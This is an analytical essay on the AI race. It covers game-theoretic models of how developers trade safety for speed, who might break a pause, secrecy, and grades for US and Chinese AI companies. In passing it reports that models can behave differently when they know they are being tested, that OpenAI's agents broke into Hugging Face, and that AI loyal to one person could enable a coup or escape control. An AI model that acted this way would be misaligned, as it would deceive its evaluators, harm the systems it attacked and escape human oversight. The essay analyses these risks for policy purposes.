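Safety research and testing take time, staff and chips that a developer could use to make its AI more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so the developers who ignore safety may build it first. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of them had already described racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage.

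Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this trade-off, on which several later models draw. A number of teams race to build the first AI, and each team has:

- a capability c, which it can't change and which is a random number between 0 and µ;
- a safety level s, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
- an enmity e towards the other teams, from 0 to 1.

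Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

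Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can still win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it will undercut the leader if

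**s − Δ > s(1 − e)**, or equivalently **s > Δ/e**.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to undercut it. If Δ/e is above 1, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader couldn't go higher without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower's expected utility would be 0.5 from undercutting it and 0.4 from losing.

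Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's enmity. A leader can therefore take more precautions and still win if it persuades its rival that losing wouldn't be so terrible, no matter what the leader thinks of the rival.

Tan expects countries that see coming second as infinitely bad to dismantle their safeguards. In the 2013 model, a leader can keep some safeguards without losing its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.3, it can't be overtaken even by a follower that takes no precautions.

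The model supports PauseAI only partly, because it attributes a team's carelessness to the closeness of the race rather than to the team's character. Even a ruthless developer would choose complete safety if it were far ahead, and a holdout that carried on for years after all its rivals had stopped might be in that position. The most dangerous case is a pause just long enough for a follower to narrowly overtake the leader. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 95%. However, a project hiding from inspectors also has a reason to hurry, even with no developer close behind.

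### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random, and compare it across cases where teams know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or nobody's. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2. A higher µ reduces the risk because capability matters more than skimping on safety.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
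|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | Δ/e | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

(Here n is the number of teams. The paper's printed formula for the overall risk in the second case appears to contain a misprint, so those figures come from averaging the safety level over the winner's possible capabilities.)

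More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the runner-up is likely to be closer. The leader is ahead by an average of 0.67 with two teams, but only 0.33 with five. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capabilities, because only weak teams gamble and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. With this limited knowledge, if µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

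More surprisingly, information can make teams less safe. Dropping a few precautions only slightly improves a team's chance of winning if it doesn't know where it stands, but a small cut in safety can decide the race when two teams know they are almost level. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as the others. With low enmity and a low µ, though, it can be better for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

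### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes the disaster hits all teams equally. In the main model of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), only the careless team suffers. Teams tend to imitate whichever strategy is succeeding, and a careless team works faster than a careful one.

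If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, the outcome depends on how likely a careless team is to have a disaster:

- **Above 78%**, careful teams do better and others copy them.
- **Between 33% and 78%**, all the teams would be better off if they were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- **Below 33%**, carelessness spreads and the teams are better off for it, because they get the prize sooner.

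Han and colleagues obtain the same results when the racers share the losses from a disaster. But a disaster in their model only wipes out the racers' gains. If it could also kill people who weren't in the race, getting the prize sooner would be hard to accept as a justification for a 30% risk. In the model, when the chance of disaster is 60%, careless teams take over in a short race, while careful teams prevail in a long one, where the rewards along the way are worth more than the final prize.

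*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which researchers learn more about controlling AI every month, so a developer that moves slowly knows more by the time it reaches each dangerous level of capability. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

Gan considers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the speed that was jointly best for them, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the baseline, would reduce the chance only to 54%.

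If this is right, a developer that refuses to slow down is dangerous even if it spends as much on safety as everyone else. But the numbers aren't estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute. This makes waiting look better than it would if safety researchers needed many more chips.

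However, racing isn't inevitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, so a follower can race without adding danger until it passes the leader. If the danger is high enough, the leader stops and waits for safety to catch up. At low levels of danger, both firms race.

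*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft student thesis, adds economic growth to the 2013 model. A large lead also helps in this version, because a leader that is far enough ahead can choose the safety level that is best for society and still win. So Currie agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one.

### Who would break a pause

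Developers disagree about how dangerous AGI is. This disagreement is an important reason to expect a holdout to be careless, but none of these models includes it. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines what happens to everyone.

For example, suppose ten developers each estimate the chance that their AGI would escape control, and each will build it if its own estimate is below 5%. The true figure is 20%. Nine developers get it roughly right and hold back, but one puts the risk at 3% and goes ahead. The only developer willing to build the AGI is the one that underestimated the risk, so a dangerous AGI gets built even though nobody is malicious or in a hurry.

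A voluntary pause would make this worse, since it would stop only the developers who take the danger seriously. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. The survey is old, and most of those programmes probably had no chance of building AGI, but it suggests that someone will see no reason to stop.

The argument is weaker when applied to a government that breaks a pause because it thinks others are cheating. Such a government may be well aware of the danger and still think that coming second would be worse.

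### A decisive advantage

An AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted could also be dangerous, because it might give the owner a decisive advantage, a lead so great that nobody could resist it. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide such a lead and fears that a dictatorship could use it to rule forever. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable because superintelligence would be so useful for coercing and manipulating people.

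Analysts have suggested several ways AI might help a country defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. It could locate the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them all. It could also run a missile defence that stopped every incoming missile, or invent new biological weapons.

The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical, because a successful first strike requires thousands of things to go right at once and the attacker can't rehearse it under real conditions. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. If an attacker had to destroy 300 weapons and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all.

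The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by using decoys or by choosing its moves at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't protect the attacker, because the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons across the border in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon points out that the United States can't safely invade North Korea, despite North Korea's tiny economy. Getting rich from AGI wouldn't remove that danger. Even a brilliant new weapon would take time to design, manufacture and bring into service, and *Against racing to AGI* adds that spies might soon remove any advantage.

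These are good reasons to doubt that the first country with AGI could conquer China or the United States, at least if AI stays within the limits Fearon describes. He concedes that his argument would fail if an AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, and he doesn't try to say what a superintelligence might be able to do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, nobody could conceive of a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

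More importantly, most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons don't protect people from their own government. A dictator needs soldiers to fire on crowds, police to make arrests and officials to carry out orders. Any of them may refuse, and such refusals have brought down rulers. AI systems and robots loyal to one person could do these jobs without refusing. Fearon cites a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that describes coups of this kind. A regime wouldn't have to defeat a foreign army or find nuclear-armed submarines to entrench itself at home, so this danger is more plausible than world conquest.

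### Secrecy

A developer breaking a treaty can't invite outsiders to test its models, and one that sees itself in an arms race may not want to. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rival countries to work together on safety.

Outside checks are particularly useful because a developer can easily be wrong about its own system. Advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the evaluation organisation METR independently investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together. If the same thing happened inside a secret project, its managers might play down the incident or fail to understand it, and other developers wouldn't learn from it.

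In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what their rivals do, and mutual restraint is harder to sustain if their progress stays hidden until they deploy a new system. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 model seems to favor secrecy, because teams take fewer risks when they know less about each other, but those teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to their rivals.

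Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab could then get ahead, so the labs would slow to the pace that was best for them jointly. In the 2013 model, the danger is greatest when teams are level, because any of them can still win by dropping precautions. That incentive would disappear in Gan's model because there would be nothing to win. Real labs publish late and withhold a good deal, and Gan notes that foreign rivals would also read the findings.

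Since countries and companies watch each other and change their plans in response, the later models are probably a better guide. They support the idea that a secretive developer makes everyone less safe, not just itself.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that secrecy also makes war more likely, because governments that can't see what their rivals have built may assume the worst. She therefore thinks a fast, open race towards AGI might be safer than a long period of uncertainty. But countries in a fast race have strong reasons not to be open.

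### Attacks by frightened rivals

A country about to lose the race to AGI might attack the country about to win. States have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from becoming too powerful. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a government might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Fearon's scepticism about a decisive advantage is only partly reassuring, because leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly thought that China's next model could find every American submarine might order the same attack as one who was right. The evidence would also be hard to interpret, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and the situation could change within weeks.

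Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why such an attack might not happen. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not stop the programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. A race could also raise tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

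War could also start by accident. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides respond to each other so fast that the fighting escalates before people can stop it. He compares it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

The risk of attack depends less on the developer's intentions than on how much its rivals fear it. Inspections let a country show that it isn't preparing to disarm anyone, which is hard for a country that has refused them. But China might be just as frightened of an American AGI as the United States would be of a Chinese one. The risk of attack is therefore a reason to fear AGI in the hands of any country that its rivals distrust, including one that considers itself cooperative.

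### If nobody can control it

If nobody can control a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the builder's character is irrelevant, because a tyrant couldn't use an escaped AI to oppress people and a careful democracy would be no better off. Rendall and colleagues compare humans controlling an unwilling superintelligence to gorillas controlling humans.

A simple formula shows when the builder matters:

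**harm = p × L + (1 − p) × h**

p is the chance that the builder loses control, L is the harm if that happens, and h is the harm from what the builder does with an AGI that obeys it. In this example, L is 100. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

| Builder | h | p if care makes a difference | Harm | p if care makes no difference | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
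| Careful | 5 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 0.95 | 95.25 |
| Non-cooperative | 40 | 0.3 | 58 | 0.95 | 97 |
| **Difference** | | | **43.5** | | **1.75** |

Who builds AGI first matters a great deal if careful developers usually keep control of it, but hardly at all if almost every developer loses control. In the second case, AGI would be far worse than no AGI, whether or not its developer was careful.

In the first case, the non-cooperative builder is both more careless and more harmful. If it were only more careless, with an h of 5, the difference would be 19. If it were only more harmful, with a p of 0.1, the difference would be 31.5. With these numbers, people should worry more about what the builder wants than about how careful it is, but a higher L would reverse that. (With an L of 1,000, carelessness alone would make a difference of 199, and the builder's intentions still only 31.5.)

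The objection also requires the two builders to have nearly the same chance of losing control, not just a high chance. If the careful builder lost control 90% of the time and the other 99% of the time, the difference in harm would be 8.9, and the careful builder would be ten times as likely to stay in control. So someone who thinks safety work helps even a little still has a reason to care who builds AGI.

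Assigning a p of 0.95 to every builder requires a lot of confidence, though Yudkowsky and Soares may be right. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. For someone that uncertain, who builds the AGI still matters, though less than in the first case.

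The fear of a rival's AGI can also make people accept a dangerous AGI of their own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. If an official thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control, then h for the rival in the formula is 100, and so is the total harm, no matter how careful the rival is. Even if the official's own country had a 50% chance of losing control, the harm would be only 52.5. An official who reasons this way will race at almost any risk, and if officials in both countries do so, neither AGI will be safe.

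### The cooperative builder's own temptations

A developer can obey every rule about training and testing an AGI and still use the finished system to seize power. The table's assumption that a careful developer would do little harm with an AGI it controlled may therefore be too generous.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies among those who might use AI to attempt a coup. Fearon doubts that any safeguard would be strong enough to let people trust even their own government with almost unlimited power. Rendall and colleagues raise the same problem with Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then oversee a worldwide safety regime, because an American monopoly on superintelligence might create a dictator at home even if it stopped one abroad.

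If h were 40 for both builders in the first case, the harm from the careful builder's AGI would rise from 14.5 to 46, and the difference between the two builders would shrink from 43.5 to 12. All of the remaining difference would come from the careful builder's lower chance of losing control.

A democracy that has joined a treaty probably has a lower h than a dictatorship that has refused to, because it has courts, elections and a free press, and may have foreign inspectors in its data centres. But those institutions work partly because leaders need the cooperation of many other people, and AGI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Inspectors could make a coup harder to prepare, but only if they checked whom the AI obeyed as well as how much computing power went into training it.

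## How cautious and cooperative the actual developers are

In American debate, the non-cooperative developer is usually assumed to be Chinese. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese AI models dangerous in November 2026 and claimed that all AI-based attacks come from them. He was wrong about the attacks, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. But some evidence supports the narrower claim that Chinese companies take fewer precautions than the leading American ones.

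### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies in six areas, from A (4 points) to F (0 points). Staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded each company.

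The table gives the overall results and the results for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of far more capable AI. "Current harms" includes a company's model scores on safety tests, its record of incidents and its military work.

| Company | Country | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
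| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C | D | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

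The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two grades apart, so on this measure knowing which company is ahead is more useful than knowing which country is. If Anthropic stopped, the score of the first AGI's developer would fall further if xAI took its place than if Z.ai did.

The averages give xAI the same weight as OpenAI, regardless of how likely each is to build AGI first. The three American companies with the best grades average 2.32, more than one and a half grades above the Chinese companies. Someone who expects one of those three to build the first American AGI therefore has better reason to prefer an American winner than the overall averages suggest.

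The preference is weaker if the main fear is loss of control. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies all failed. The reviewers judged even the constructive attempts in this area "entirely inadequate". On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI.

### What the grades leave out

Many of the indicators reward disclosure, so a company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would get a poor grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, which may partly explain why the panel found it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

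Some indicators also have little to do with how carefully a company trains its models, such as whether it answered the institute's survey, endorsed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, or reports under a G7 process. China isn't a member of the G7. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it may judge the whole industry harshly, but that wouldn't obviously favour either country.

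A bigger problem is that the nine companies don't include Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model in the rankings described earlier. The Chinese company that may be closest to the frontier therefore has no grade. The evidence also stops a month before the attack on Hugging Face, which might have changed OpenAI's grade.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models directly. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* summarises CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, especially on software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were less secure.

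Most of CAISI's other results concern capability and are weak evidence of how careful developers are. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. That summer, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. These results are mildly reassuring because a model that is weak at hacking does less damage if its developer is careless. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so it isn't a neutral judge of Chinese companies, but Britain's participation makes the Kimi result easier to trust.

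Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. Publishing weights may be acceptable for a model well below the frontier, but would be reckless for an AGI that could help people make biological weapons. But a company that gives away its best model can't easily use it to dominate everyone else.

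CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot can evidently control its models' behaviour quite closely when the state cares about the result. This is a reason to fear that a Chinese AGI would serve the government against its citizens, but it isn't evidence that the company is careless.

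### Chinese safety rules

The big American companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond to any they find. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published any. The Future of Life Institute reports that these three companies' ratings result largely from Chinese regulation and little from their own leadership on safety. Reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

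There are some exceptions. Alibaba Cloud discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to pursue unintended goals, and Z.ai has some protection against threats from models it uses internally.

Deferring to the government is also less negligent when the government has binding rules. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion. American companies write most of their own safety frameworks and can change them. A Chinese regulator that already controls public releases could also stop one fairly easily.

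China's 2023 rules don't cover AI systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public there. A model could escape control during training or while doing research inside a lab, before any regulator had to approve it. The rules are therefore stricter about what chatbots tell Chinese citizens than about the accidents that worry pause advocates.

### What Beijing has offered

Chinese leaders talk about loss of control more readily than Trump does. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the September 2026 talks in Washington, where Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That day, Euronews'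 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions.

China has also supported international institutions. It signed the Bletchley Park declaration, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. As chair of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in 2026, China put safe deployment on the agenda. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that the Chinese chair of the officials' meetings said the members had reached an important consensus.

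None of this commits China to stop or slow AI development. When journalists asked about the American slowdown proposals in September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" and warned against fear-mongering and vicious competition. A government can sincerely want both more AI and human control over it. Beijing has shown it will join talks, but nobody has yet tested whether it would accept a limit on training.

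### Is China racing to build AGI?

Some Chinese developers are clearly trying to build AGI, though that doesn't mean that the state is trying to get there first. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reported three developments in September 2026 that suggest a race:

- Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main arena of rivalry between superpowers.
- Z.ai raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) and set aside 60% of it for its next model and for work on a system that could train itself.
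- Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Lab, and engineers from ByteDance submitted a paper with a five-stage roadmap towards AI that improves its own code.

Chen's article is the best evidence of what the leadership thinks, but he also called for strong safety frameworks and global governance. Z.ai's plan, a roadmap in a research paper, shows what one company wants and is far from being a state programme.

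Other evidence suggests that building AGI first is not Beijing's priority. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely the country uses AI, not for when it builds AGI. Chinese companies also seem oddly reluctant to buy American chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. He thinks China wants to develop its own chips but is probably many years behind.

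A government that expected AGI within two years and thought the winner would take everything would presumably buy every H200 it could. But one preparing for a ten-year race might reasonably decide not to depend on its opponent's chips. The evidence therefore counts more against a Chinese sprint to AGI than against a long competition. It could also become outdated quickly if Chinese leaders decided American labs were close to AGI.

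American officials are more open about wanting to win. After returning from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (his administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI), and Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead. Chinese officials could cite Trump's remark as evidence that the United States treats AI as a race.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments talk to each other about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges during trade consultations in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called these talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials from both had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

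At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

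A channel for the US and China to tell each other about AI incidents could prevent a war that neither side wants. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first need domestic rules that made companies report serious incidents, and then a threshold for when to tell the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

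Early in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The announced results of the Shenzhen meeting were much vaguer. Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details about their content, their timing or how the countries would apply them.

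Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement extends that principle to other major military action. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

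Even if both countries kept this promise, it would not delay AGI, because a company could train a superintelligence without letting it launch missiles. Bessent insisted that the agreement didn't affect the competition, and the Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

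Few experts expect the dialogue to lead to a treaty soon. Chan considers an arms control agreement for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is willing to talk because Trump is confident that America is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks talks are harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, a shrinking American lead could make Washington less willing to negotiate without making Beijing any more willing.

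### How a call to pause looks from behind

When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, several Chinese engineers reacted with suspicion or anger. Exame quotes Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, who argued that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, while those still building their careers can't. He wrote that a general pause could close the frontier to companies trying to catch up before they can compete. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and then change its rules.

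These posts are by a few individuals, but state media made a similar argument. A Global Times commentary accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of proposing a quiet AI cold war. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same state-run newspaper, quoted experts who saw little difference between the executives who wanted to slow down and the politicians who refused, saying both wanted to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

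A pause can hurt the follower more than the leader, even if it applies equally to both countries. Suppose China is seven months behind the United States. If both countries stop today, China stays behind for as long as the pause lasts, and American companies can keep running better models on more chips. If both halve their speed, China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level. PauseAI's treaty would have a similar effect, since existing systems would stay in use.

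The two countries could instead agree on a ceiling at the current American level and let China catch up before both stopped. China would have less reason to object, but the United States would have to give up its lead, which Bessent says it must keep. China would also still have fewer chips than the United States. Negotiators would probably have to compensate one side, perhaps by sharing access to the best existing models.

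The wider package made the American proposal look even worse from China. Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls and action against distillation and the theft of model weights, and he predicted that these measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly within three to five years. He didn't make that prediction about the slowdown itself, but a Chinese official who read both proposals in one essay could reasonably conclude that he wanted both a pause and an American victory.

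How a rival interprets chip controls affects safety as well as diplomacy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions if its lead is larger or if the follower is less afraid of losing. Suppose chip controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4, but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 by convincing the follower that the leader meant it harm. The leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, so the race would be more dangerous despite the larger lead.

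The Chinese critics have their own interests, since people who want to catch up benefit if everyone dismisses the danger as an American excuse. Amodei's wish to keep an American lead doesn't make him wrong about the risk. An American AGI that escaped control could kill people in Shanghai as easily as in San Francisco, so China might benefit from a slowdown even if the Americans proposed it for selfish reasons.

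### Who fits which meaning

The evidence points to different actors depending on whether "non-cooperative" means rejecting shared limits, being careless or seeking to dominate others.

| Actor | Rejects shared limits | Careless | Seeks to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Opposes global regulation | Has no comparable grade | Wants to win and is expanding military AI |
| Chinese government | Supports talks, but has not offered to stop | Regulates public services more than research | Calls AI an arena of rivalry and requires censorship |
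| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Support a joint pause on strict conditions | Best grades, but none above C+ | Have dropped earlier bans on military work |
| xAI | Unclear | F, with no evidence of a meaningful safety team | Seeks military partnerships |
| Chinese companies | Some staff object to a pause | D- to F, with Moonshot AI ungraded | Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny alleged military ties |

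No global pause exists yet, so no country has a record of keeping or breaking one. Public statements suggest that the United States is more likely than China to stay outside an agreement, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But China risks little by favouring cooperation while the United States refuses it. A serious American offer that included inspections would test Chinese intentions much better than more public statements would.

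Carelessness is the easiest charge to support against Chinese companies, at least the three that the panel graded, but the same evidence supports it against xAI and Mistral. An American who fears a careless developer therefore has about as much reason to worry about xAI as about DeepSeek, and a law that slowed only the more careful American companies could help either company.

There is much less evidence about who would use AGI to dominate others. China's censorship gives its citizens good reason to fear an AGI that obeys the state, but it doesn't show that China would use one to conquer its rivals. VOA quotes an analyst who says that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, has announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Each country can see that the other is preparing to use AI in war, but not what it would do with AGI.

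## What happens when only the most cautious companies pause

If a pause is voluntary, the companies most worried about AI are the most likely to join it. Because of this selection effect, the companies that continue will be less careful, on average, than the industry was before, even though no company has become more reckless.

Suppose that three companies are trying to build AGI, and that they differ in speed and care:

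| Company | Months until it builds AGI | Chance that its AGI escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 10% |
| B | 30 | 20% |
| C | 36 | 40% |

If nobody pauses, A builds the first AGI and the risk is 10%. If A stops for good, B builds it six months later and the risk is 20%. If A persuades B to stop as well, C builds it and the risk is 40%. The average risk among the companies still in the race also rises, from 23% to 30% and then to 40%. The risk rises with each company that joins the pause until C joins, when it falls to zero.

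The example depends on A being the fastest company as well as the most careful. If C were the fastest, A's pause would not change who built the first AGI. A's pause might also make B safer, because B would have six more months of other people's safety research to draw on, including A's. But B's risk would have to fall by half just to make up for losing A.

The unilateralist's curse, described earlier, is a similar problem, but it depends on someone underestimating the danger. Selection can do harm even if B and C know exactly how dangerous their systems are but care less about the danger than A does.

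### The 2023 pause debate

In 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI between forecasters, campaigners and other people who thought AI was dangerous. According to an Astral Codex Ten summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the open letter asking for one. One objection was that the companies most concerned about safety would be the most likely to obey a pause, so unless somebody could enforce it on the others, it would penalise the careful companies "for no gain".

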